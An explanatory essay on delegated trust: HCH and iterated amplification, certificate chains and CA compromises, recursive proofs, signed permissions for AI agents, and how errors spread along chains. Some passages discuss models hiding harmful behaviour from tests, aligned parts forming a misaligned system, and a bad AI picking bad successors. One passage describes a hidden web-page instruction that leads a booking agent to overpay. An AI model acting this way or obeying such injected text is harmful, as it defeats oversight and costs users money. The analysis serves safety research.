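If everyone above the bottom level asks three questions, each to a new helper, a tree with three levels has 39 helpers and one with 20 levels has about 5.2 billion. Each helper still reads one question, asks at most three and combines any answers. If this takes each person an hour, and everyone on a level works at once, the 20-level tree gives its final answer after 21 hours and does about 600,000 years of work. If everyone asks only one question instead, 20 levels form a line of 20 helpers, and the total is 21 hours of work.

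As with the helpers in the last section, a tree with a fixed number of levels can't do anything that one polynomial-time program couldn't. The tree can add something only if the number of levels grows with the size of the question.

Hugh could do all the work himself if he had unlimited time and paper. Christiano has agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. The tree may add a great deal to what a person could do in a day, but nothing to what they could do with unlimited time.

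### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody can hire 5.2 billion copies of one person. Iterated amplification and distillation is a way to train a model to give the answers that such a tree would give:

1. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model. This is amplification.
2. The developers train the model to predict the answers that the person and the copies reach together. This is distillation.
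3. They repeat both steps with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions they could answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use it to answer questions that break down into the ones it has learned, and the model then learns these new answers too. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that the model imitates, but the model answers without running the tree.

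If the model answered every question exactly as the person would with its help, further training would change nothing. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as this end point.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times. A model that can handle 16 repetitions can handle 32 if the overseer uses it twice. The models learned all five tasks with 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

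However, a short program split the questions in place of a person. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

### What a perfect tree could compute

In 2020 Hubinger worked out which problems HCH could solve, assuming that the person can carry out any polynomial-time program and that training produces a model that imitates perfectly.

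In weak HCH, the members exchange ordinary text of polynomial length. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof uses only a line of helpers. Each member receives the contents of a computer's memory, carries out one step of the computation and passes the new contents on. This works because a polynomial amount of memory fits in a message and the line can be exponentially long.

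Hubinger soon corrected this to a larger class, EXP, which contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Such a program may fill an exponentially large memory, which no message can hold. The members therefore ask about one memory cell at a time:

1. Someone asks what cell 5,000,000 contains after step 8,000,000.
2. The answer depends only on a few facts about step 7,999,999, such as what the cell contained and whether the machine was changing it. The member asks one question about each.
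3. The members who receive those questions ask about step 7,999,998, and so on down to step 0, where everyone knows what the memory contains.

The questions stay short because even a number as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only 302 digits.

The first result was true but understated what weak HCH can do. Theorists have proved that EXP contains problems outside P, so this tree reaches conclusions that the person could not reach alone in polynomial time. The similar claim about interactive proofs still depends on an unproved assumption. In strong HCH, messages can include pointers to longer texts stored elsewhere. Hubinger proved that this version can solve any problem that a program can solve in finite time.

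Language models that call copies of themselves have similar powers in theory. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies models that can hand a subtask to a fresh copy and get back only its answer. If each copy can read S words at once and the copies can call each other to any depth, the system can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S. No system of this general kind can do more. If the depth is fixed, the system can do no more than a single model that regularly summarises its notes and discards the originals.

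These results describe an ideal that nobody can build. The tree in the EXP proof has a level for every step of the computation, so an exponentially long computation needs an exponentially deep tree. According to Hubinger, reaching HCH exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The person could not check the answers, so they would also have to know that training had succeeded.

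One reader of the proofs drew the stronger conclusion that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build a perfectly trained model of this kind. A safety argument that assumes such a model would then not apply to any real system. Another reader thought the proofs were still a worthwhile check, like a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions.

Christiano had already noted that a version of HCH built from a real predictor can't be more capable than that predictor. In a trained system, then, the imagined tree provides a training target for questions where no person could give the right answer, but it adds no computing power.

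### Can many short efforts replace a long one?

Yudkowsky published a long critique of Christiano's approach in 2018, with Christiano's replies. He imagined copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, each running for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asked how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus, if none of them would run long enough to understand it. They could carry out the steps of a program that invents it, but the invention would then come from the program rather than from their own reasoning.

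The copies have so little time because training needs many examples of people at work, and a month of work per example would cost too much. Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be split, and that experiments on simple tasks should settle it. He expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually.

Some work also has to happen in a fixed order, as a critic argued in a 2025 exchange about passing safety research to AI systems. Suppose a program scrambles a 64-bit number a million times, and each scrambling needs the result of the one before. A second helper can't start on the second half until the first has finished. The tree could halve the time only by having a separate helper run the second half from each possible halfway result, and there are about 18 billion billion of those.

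Christiano and colleagues had answered part of this in 2018. Their copies can work one after another, because the aim is a better answer, not necessarily a faster one. The critic next argued that each copy can pass only a limited message to the next. This limit does no harm in the scrambling example, because the message is a single number. But a researcher who spends six months on a problem learns a lot that would be hard to write down.

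Yang and colleagues proved that every computation can be split into parts that need little context, so short messages are no barrier in principle. But the number of parts may be enormous, and each may be as small as one machine step. The theorem doesn't show that a human line of thought can be split into parts that a person would find meaningful.

Christiano and colleagues also argued that splitting a task among copies of a model doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the developers can train the model on their joint answers and start the next round with the improved model.

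This works only if the copies keep helping in later rounds. Yudkowsky gave the example of a Go-playing network whose moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. A second network trained to imitate the first one's later states can't get past that point. Programs such as AlphaGo avoided this problem because the rules of Go determine who has won. Amplification has no such outside score and relies on the person's judgement of the answers. Christiano accepted that the method depends on where human thinking would eventually lead, but did not think this was a strong objection.

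### Do safe members make a safe tree?

Very small steps make it easier to split the work but harder for anyone to know what the work is for. Yudkowsky imagined good people operating a computer by hand, each changing one symbol at a time. If the program does harm, they can't prevent it, however good they are, because none of them understands the program. He concluded that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned.

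Christiano agreed, and said that his argument didn't rest on that assumption. In his view, misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever output wins the most approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. The person at the top therefore has to trust both the agents and the method of combining them. Christiano conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search, which would put the project "back to square one".

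Limiting what each member sees makes members harder to manipulate, because a short question leaves little room for a manipulative message. But a commenter on Christiano's work pointed out that the members may then be unable to notice an attack spread over many harmless-looking questions.

The members of a trained tree are also models rather than people. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI system that writes a program to solve Rubik's cubes. Tests can confirm that the program works, but they can't rule out that it also does something else, such as secretly sending mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would not add such a feature. But he argued that a machine would probably have to be more intelligent than a person to imitate them exactly, and so would already be dangerous. A less exact imitation might hide something that no human could detect.

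Christiano agreed that exact imitation was not plausible. He planned to have a stronger overseer, made up of a person and several copies of the current model, inspect the workings of the next model. He also wanted techniques for finding situations in which a model would behave badly. He considered both problems hard and wrote that he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

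### Could the tree recognise an insight?

People sometimes solve a problem after months of thought without knowing where the solution came from. They can't break a process they don't understand into sub-questions. Hubinger notes that if important tasks need such insights and trees of people can't reproduce them, amplification would lose out to other ways of building AI.

Christiano replied that search can take the place of insight. If a solution consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, and a large enough tree could try them all. Training reduces the computation needed, because the model first learns from shorter problems which early choices don't lead to a solution, and the next round can skip them.

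This works only if some member can recognise the solution. A member can check a proof line by line without knowing how anyone thought of it. But the value of a new concept may be clear only to someone who has spent years in the field, and a tree of short-lived copies has no such member. The copies could try to split that judgement into parts too, but this may not be possible. A wide search may also turn up answers that look good to the members but aren't, and Christiano called avoiding this the difficult part.

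Skills that people can't explain raise a similar problem. A good translator relies on a feel for both languages. A model can pick this up by copying the translator's work, but may lose it if it has to translate in small, explained steps. Christiano answered that copying human expertise raises problems of its own, not all of which have clean answers.

### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested whether people can split up the thinking on a problem. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

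The players started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people. A mistake in a single line of code probably caused it to fail, and no player found the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. That participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

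The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but Ought didn't compare the two directly. Many puzzles received little work, and the players had no practice at splitting problems. The players also worked in a line and all saw the original puzzle, whereas helpers in a tree would each get a separate question.

A second experiment came closer to a tree. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims, each with its own quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without access to the review itself. A claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

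| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The steps of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who had not read the review could therefore reject most false claims, but they also rejected most true ones. The second level added very little. Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data, and with other settings the accuracy for two-level arguments fell to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

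The mistakes show that splitting a task can lose evidence that is spread across a text. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only these had reason to accept it. The full review made clear that the characters were older, but no short quotation could show this.

In the 2025 exchange, the critic said Ought's test of the idea "did not work at all". That is too strong for the second experiment, which beat guessing. Both experiments were also far smaller than the trees the theory describes. An earlier defence of Ought was that it chose hard tasks because success on them would have been informative, so failure doesn't rule the method out. The defence is reasonable, but it means that no affordable experiment with people could count strongly against the method.

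### Language models that split their own work

Researchers can build much larger trees out of language models. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model and let the model write code that examines parts of the text and passes them to other models. At depth 1 these helpers answer directly, and at greater depths they can call helpers of their own. The table gives scores out of 100 for two models from 2025. GPT-5 used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, as its helper.

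| Model and task | No helpers | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries in a long list | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about a body of code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, research in 1,000 documents | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, totals over a long list | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about a body of code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

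Depth helped GPT-5 most on the first task, which splits naturally into many small comparisons. GPT-5 scored only 0.1 on that task when it had to read the whole list directly. Qwen3-Coder often did worse with more depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent coding errors, which its helpers made too.

Two papers from March 2026 are less favourable to trees of helpers. *Think, But Don't Overthink* found that increasing the depth from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy and made runs much slower. One model spent more than 12 minutes on a single question, and models kept making new calls to check answers they already had. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* compared helpers with a single model that reviews and revises its own search programs. On long texts the single model could do better in less time, so much of the earlier gain may have come from keeping the text outside the model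 rather than from the tree.

Results are better when someone else has already worked out how to split the task. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on step-by-step records of a standard method for logic puzzles, in which each copy fixes one more variable and passes the rest to a new copy. The small model solved 95% of medium puzzles, compared with 65% for a general model nearly 80 times its size. On puzzles harder than any in its training, it scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

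Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found the same dependence with GPT-5.2 on a set of long reasoning problems. The model solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with helpers, and 65.6% with helpers and a prompt that explained how to split the problems. In mathematics, its score fell from 26% alone to 5.6% with helpers, but rose to 32% when the prompt included this explanation.

In all these tests the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which ways of splitting the task worked. An overseer who needs the tree because they can't judge the answer can't check this way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists as open questions which tasks can be split usefully and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are split.

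*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI system to split complex tasks into parts that a human-level system can judge, on the grounds that splitting by people is too hard to extend to such tasks. The person at the top would then have to trust the stronger system's choice of questions. If that system left out the question about risks in the transit example, every answer in the tree could be correct and the person could still choose the wrong design.

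## What does a certificate chain pass on?

When a browser opens a secure website, it relies on a short chain of delegated trust. The browser must check that the key the site presents belongs to, say, example.org, and it cannot do this alone. The chain passes on the authority to vouch that a key belongs to a name.

The links in a certificate chain are digital signatures. A signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. Nobody without the private key should be able to produce a signature that passes the check. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, and the organisations that issue certificates are called certificate authorities.

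### How a browser checks a site

A site such as example.org typically sends the browser two certificates. The first links the name example.org to the site's key and is signed with an intermediate key. The second certifies the intermediate key and is signed with a root key. The browser already has the root key, because the maker of the browser or the operating system put it on a built-in list. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper, 2005) calls such a key a trust anchor. Few users have looked at this list, so in practice their first link is the company that chose it.

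RFC 5280, an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2008, sets out the checks for a certificate chain. The browser starts at the root and works down.

| Check | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Signature | The key one step nearer the root signed this certificate |
| Dates | Today falls within the certificate's period of validity |
| Revocation | The issuer has not withdrawn the certificate |
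| Authority to issue | Each intermediate certificate has a mark that allows its key to sign others |
| Path length | No more intermediates follow than the certificates above allow |
| Name limits | The site's name is on every list of permitted names above it and on no list of excluded ones |

Certificates are public, so anyone can copy one. The site must therefore also sign part of the opening exchange with its private key, which a copier does not have.

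Some of the checks are weaker than they look. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, one certificate-checking library rejects an intermediate certificate if the field listing its key's permitted uses is present but omits certificate signing. If the field is missing, the check passes, as RFC 5280 allows.

### Authority can only narrow

Let P be the set of names that the path allows so far, and let the next certificate permit the names in A and exclude those in E. The path then allows only names in both P and A that are not in E. Path length works similarly. If up to L more intermediates may follow, and the next one sets its own limit of m, the new limit is the smaller of L − 1 and m.

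Suppose a university receives an intermediate certificate limited to names ending in example.org, with a path length of 0. The university can certify mail.example.org, but browsers reject any certificate it signs for a bank's website. They also reject any further intermediate certificate it creates.

No certificate can expand the set of names or the path length permitted by the certificates above it, so an intermediate can never authorize anything that the root could not have authorized directly.

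Limits on the root itself are less binding. According to the IETF's *Using Trust Anchor Constraints during Certification Path Processing*, RFC 5280 requires software to use the root's name and key, but enforcing any limits on the root is optional. Two programs can therefore give the same root different amounts of authority. A program can also set its own limits, as Liu (2025) notes in a draft guide for browsers.

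### What the intermediate links are for

Before issuing a certificate, an authority tests whether the applicant controls the domain name, for example by asking the applicant to put a file with random contents at a certain address on the site. The browser's information about who controls the name comes from this test, and it would be just as good if the root's operator ran the test and signed the result. The intermediate links exist mainly for safety and convenience.

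A root key needs to sign only a few intermediate certificates over many years, so its operator can keep it in a device with no network connection. Intermediate keys may sign millions of certificates and must be constantly available, which exposes them to intruders. This arrangement puts the greater risk on the keys that are easier to replace. It also lets different teams or companies issue certificates without sharing a private key.

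In a case from October 2026, a researcher called Wayne obtained the private keys of eight intermediates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* that the keys could be recovered in under a second. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here" with each key. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that anyone with one of these keys could have impersonated any website. The rules let an authority narrow what an intermediate may certify but don't require it, and the limits in this case did not prevent such impersonation.

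Firefox and Chrome blocked the intermediates on the day Wayne reported them, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after Apple. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Chrome blocked the keys themselves, which covered every certificate containing them and needed no update or restart. Many other programs never check revocation data, so they kept accepting the stolen keys until somebody updated the software.

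### One bad authority is enough

Browsers trust more than a hundred roots and accept a path from any of them. Although every link in a path has to be good, an attacker needs only one bad authority on the whole list, even one the site's owner has never dealt with.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 authorities each have a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker obtain a false certificate for a given site. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding a very careful authority doesn't make the others safer. A site owner can publish a record of which authorities may certify the site, and authorities have to check it before they issue a certificate. But browsers don't check it, so it doesn't protect against an authority that an intruder controls.

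DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, failed in this way in 2011. An intruder entered its network in June and on 10 July issued a certificate covering all of Google's main sites. The certificate passed every check on the path. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found 531 false certificates. It also found that browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the Google certificate in August, so somebody was probably reading those people's email.

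The path checks missed the fraud, but Chrome caught it because it happened to contain a separate list of the authorities that Google used. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why the browser was showing a warning. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar's roots, which also cut off its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government. The company was bankrupt before the end of September.

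### Evidence from outside the chain

After these events, the Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public so that site owners can look for false ones. Authorities submit each new certificate to logs that anyone can read, and the logs return signed promises to include it, usually within 24 hours. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without such promises.

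A log stores its certificates in a hash tree, or Merkle tree. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same fingerprint. The log hashes each certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left at the top. To show that a certificate is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can then recompute the top hash. For a billion certificates, this takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, so the log can't delete an entry without detection.

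With such a log, Google could have found the DigiNotar certificate within about a day instead of seven weeks. The log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if the site's owner, or someone acting for them, is watching. A dishonest log operator could also show one tree to the victim and another to everyone else, unless people compare the top hashes they received. Still, the evidence doesn't depend on the authority's own account of what it issued.

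### The assumption that every link shares

The links of a certificate path may belong to different companies in different countries, but most use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. If someone finds a way to compute private keys from public ones for either kind, every authority that uses it fails at once. Keeping the root's private key offline doesn't help, because the attacker needs only the public key.

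An earlier failure involved hashing. An authority signs the hash of a certificate, so the signature is also valid for any other certificate with the same hash. In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues exploited this in MD5, an old hash function that some authorities still used. They built two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary site and one for an intermediate, and had an authority sign the first. Copying the signature to the second gave them the power to certify any site. The authority had not granted that power, but the resulting chain would have passed every check in RFC 5280.

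Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These are faults in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there and no software update can repair the affected algorithms. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public, and three days earlier the NSA (the US government's code-breaking agency) and two other federal bodies had also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

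Neither statement names an algorithm. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. It bases this on a list in the NSA's guidance of algorithms that operators should look for. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind. Leaving one out therefore doesn't prove that it is unsafe. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken.

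Within days, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. The emphasis on authorities makes sense because an attacker who can compute an authority's private key can certify a new key under a site's name, so the site's owner gains nothing by choosing a stronger key. Browsers have to prevent this by refusing to trust the weak authority.

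### Moving to new signatures

The replacements are post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The new weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, because these rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed a faster transition.

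Certificates are behind encryption in the move to post-quantum methods. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, already use post-quantum methods to set up encryption keys but still use older certificates. Encryption came first because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it years later, whereas a forged certificate is useful only while browsers still accept it. An attack that works on ordinary computers makes forged certificates an urgent problem too.

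Size is the main practical obstacle to post-quantum certificates. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's ML-DSA standard, takes 2,420. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that simply swapping the algorithms would push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes and break roughly 5% of connections.

Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by using the same kind of tree as the transparency logs. The authority puts a large batch of certificates in a tree and signs the batch once. Browsers fetch information about the signed batches in the background, so a site has to send only the hashes that place its certificate in the tree. iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構* puts the data at 736 bytes, compared with 7,260 for the ordinary method. That is 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, enough for a tree of about 8 million certificates.

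Cloudflare has applied to four browser and operating-system makers to have its new certificate authority accepted, according to Zorz (2026) in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, has more than €1 million in funding to develop a new authority of its own (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Apple's rules for the new certificates require three cosignatures and limit validity to seven days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*. This short validity limits the damage a certificate can do, even in programs that ignore revocation.

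The new chains will again share an assumption. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and newer algorithms have survived fewer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. The process worked as it should, because the flaw was found before anyone relied on HAWK, but the attack also shows that a post-quantum design can fail for reasons unrelated to quantum computers.

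### When each link proves its work

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a statement, but the statement may still be false. A proof, such as the interactive proofs described earlier, gives the reader a reason to believe the statement no matter who sends it.

Paul Valiant showed in 2008 how to make a chain out of such proofs, in a method called incrementally verifiable computation. Suppose a calculation starts from a known value z₀ and applies the same program F a million times, with a different company carrying out each step. After step i, the company passes on the result zᵢ and a short proof πᵢ. The next company does three things:

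1. It computes zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ).
2. It runs the checking program on πᵢ.
3. It produces a new proof, πᵢ₊₁, that it did both correctly and that the check succeeded.

Each proof covers one step and the validity of the previous proof, so the last proof covers every step. The person at the end needs to check only that proof, whereas with signatures they would have to trust a million companies. A dishonest company can refuse to continue the chain, but it can't make a wrong result pass the check.

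Recursive proofs don't grow as the chain gets longer, because checking a proof takes much less computation than redoing the work. Mina, a blockchain launched in 2021, uses one to let a user check its current state with about 22 kilobytes of data, however many transactions came before.

In principle, the person at the end could have run F a million times and reached the same result. The chain saves that work, and it lets companies that don't trust each other divide the calculation. The person still has to trust the checking program, the cryptographic assumptions behind the proofs and the choice of F and z₀. If F is an AI model, the proof shows that somebody ran that model on a given input, but the model's answer can still be wrong.

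### How deep can the proofs go?

When proofs are very short, acceptable proofs of false statements exist, and security depends on nobody being able to find one. So πᵢ₊₁ has to show that the company actually had an acceptable πᵢ. Showing that one exists is not enough, since one exists even for a wrong result.

Cryptographers express this with an extractor, a procedure that takes any program able to produce an acceptable proof and recovers the evidence behind it. To show that a whole chain is secure, they apply the extractor to the last company's program and recover the previous proof. The extractor and that program together form a new program that produces the previous proof, so they can apply the extractor again. They repeat this until they reach the false step.

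If each extraction takes twice as long as the program it works on, 40 steps multiply the time by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. For a forger who needs one second, the extraction would then take about 35,000 years. The usual security proof has to show that a forger could break the underlying cryptography in a feasible time, so with this kind of extractor it works only up to a limited depth.

Nir Bitansky, Ran Canetti, Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer reduced the problem in 2013 by arranging the proofs in a tree. If each new proof covers 100 earlier ones, a million steps need only three levels. Chiesa and others later showed that recursion loses almost no security if the extractor can recover the evidence from a single run of the program. Some proof systems have such extractors in idealized models, where a perfectly random function replaces a real hash function. The limit on depth is thus a gap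 in what cryptographers can prove, not a known way to forge a proof. Real systems often go deeper than the older theorems cover.

### Signed permission for AI agents

AI agents now book travel, buy goods and pass parts of the work to other agents, so a shop needs to know whether an agent really acts for its customer. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues propose three linked credentials. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation token signed by the user, sets out what the agent may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, has users sign "mandates", which can cover an exact basket of goods or, if the user won't be present, set conditions such as a maximum price.

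An agent may need to pass on part of its permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero, suggests tokens based on macaroons, a design that Google researchers published in 2014. Suppose a travel service gives an assistant a token with a secret code t₀ and a limit of $500. To let a booking agent spend at most $200, the assistant combines t₀ with the new limit in a one-way calculation and gets a new code, t₁. It passes on t₁ and both limits, but not t₀. The service can repeat the calculation to check t₁. The booking agent can add further limits in the same way, but it can't remove the $200 limit, because that would take t₀, which it can't work out from t₁.

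As with certificates, authority can only narrow from one link to the next, but this does not limit the total spent across several tokens. If the assistant has permission to spend $500, it could give five booking agents tokens for $200 each, and together they could spend $1,000. Each token is narrower than the original permission, so the service has to keep a running total to prevent this.

Recording who delegated to whom doesn't by itself restrict anyone. RFC 8693, a widely used standard for exchanging access tokens, allows a token to list every earlier party in the chain. But it requires services to base their access decisions on the current party alone and to treat the earlier ones only as information. The list is mainly useful to someone investigating afterwards.

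A valid token shows that the holder of the user's key granted a permission, and that the request falls within it. Suppose the booking agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to buy from a certain seller, and pays $190 for a ticket that costs $60 elsewhere. The signatures are genuine and the price is under the limit, so every check succeeds. The checks would also succeed if the agent had misunderstood the destination, or if the user had signed without reading the terms. Tomašev and colleagues want delegation to depend on whether someone can verify the outcome, and would keep splitting a task until its parts are easy enough to check. A train ticket may be simple to check, since the user can look at the date, route and price. Checking is much harder when the agent's task is to write a large program or judge another agent's work.

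## Do errors build up, fade or get passed on?

The regulator and the auditor in the example each judged correctly 95% of the time, so both were right only about 90% of the time. If every further link multiplied this figure by 0.95, a chain of 50 links would be reliable less than 8% of the time. Real chains can do better because a bad link sometimes has a good successor, and even if this happens rarely, it changes how reliable a long chain is.

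### A model with two numbers

Suppose every link is either good or bad, where "good" means whatever matters to the person relying on the chain, such as being honest, competent or free of a certain flaw. Let a be the chance that a link is good if the link before it was good. Let b, the recovery rate, be the chance that a link is good if the link before it was bad. Number the links from 0, and let P(n) be the probability that link n is good.

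1. Link n + 1 can be good after a good link, with probability a × P(n), or after a bad one, with probability b × (1 − P(n)).
2. Adding these gives P(n + 1) = b + (a − b)P(n).
3. One value, L, stays the same under this rule. Solving L = b + (a − b)L gives L = b/(1 − a + b).
4. Subtracting the equation for L from the equation in step 2 gives P(n + 1) − L = (a − b)(P(n) − L). So each new link multiplies the distance from L by a − b.

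After n links, therefore,

P(n) = L + (a − b)ⁿ(P(0) − L).

The table shows the probability that a link is good when a = 0.99.

| Links after the first | b = 0, good first link | b = 0.05, good first link | b = 0.05, bad first link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 0.384 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.841 | 0.796 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.834 | 0.832 |

Without recovery, errors only build up. With a recovery rate of 5%, the probability that a link is good settles at 0.833 whatever its starting value, so the first link eventually stops mattering. A run of good links lasts 100 links on average, because each new link has a 1% chance of ending it, while a run of bad links lasts 20 on average, because that chance is 5%. In the long run, about 100 of every 120 links are therefore good, which gives the 0.833.

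A chain may recover only by luck. Suppose that 5% of the available candidates are good and that bad links choose at random. If good links also chose at random, only 5% of links would be good. The share is instead 83% because good links nearly always choose good successors. But a bad link may prefer a bad successor, as Agent-4 did in *AI 2027*, and b could then be close to zero.

If a single bad link can do permanent harm, a high recovery rate doesn't help, because every link has to be good. With a good first link, the chance of this is 0.99ⁿ after n links, or 0.605 after 50.

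Errors can also stop building up without any recovery, if the links improve quickly enough. Suppose the first link is good, b is 0, and the failure rate starts at 1% and halves at each step. The chance that no link ever fails is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on, or about 0.98 even for an endless chain. The hoped-for "basin of good deference", in which sufficiently trustworthy AI systems build successors more trustworthy than themselves, depends on this kind of improvement.

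A slower improvement is not enough for an endless chain. If the links' failure rates are 1%, half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, the chance that no link has failed falls toward zero as the chain grows, but so slowly that it takes roughly 10³⁰ links to reach one half.

### Fading foundations

In a similar debate about reasons, philosophers have long asked whether any of the original probability remains if each belief is only probable and rests on another that is only probable. David Hume thought that reason, left to itself, would lead to the "total extinction of belief", because every judgement needs a check, and every check is another fallible judgement. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) replies that reason doesn't oblige us to keep checking our checks.

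In 1929 the philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis argued that a chain of probable reasons must end in something certain. Otherwise, he thought, we would have to multiply infinitely many probabilities smaller than one, and the result would be zero. Bertrand Russell made the same argument in 1948.

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) shows that the argument leaves out a term for cases where a belief is true but the reason for it is false. In the two-number model, Lewis and Russell had in effect set b to zero. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out the mistake to both of them. Russell accepted the correction in a letter of 1949. Lewis doubted that it would make any difference, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain could give a probability other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without replying.

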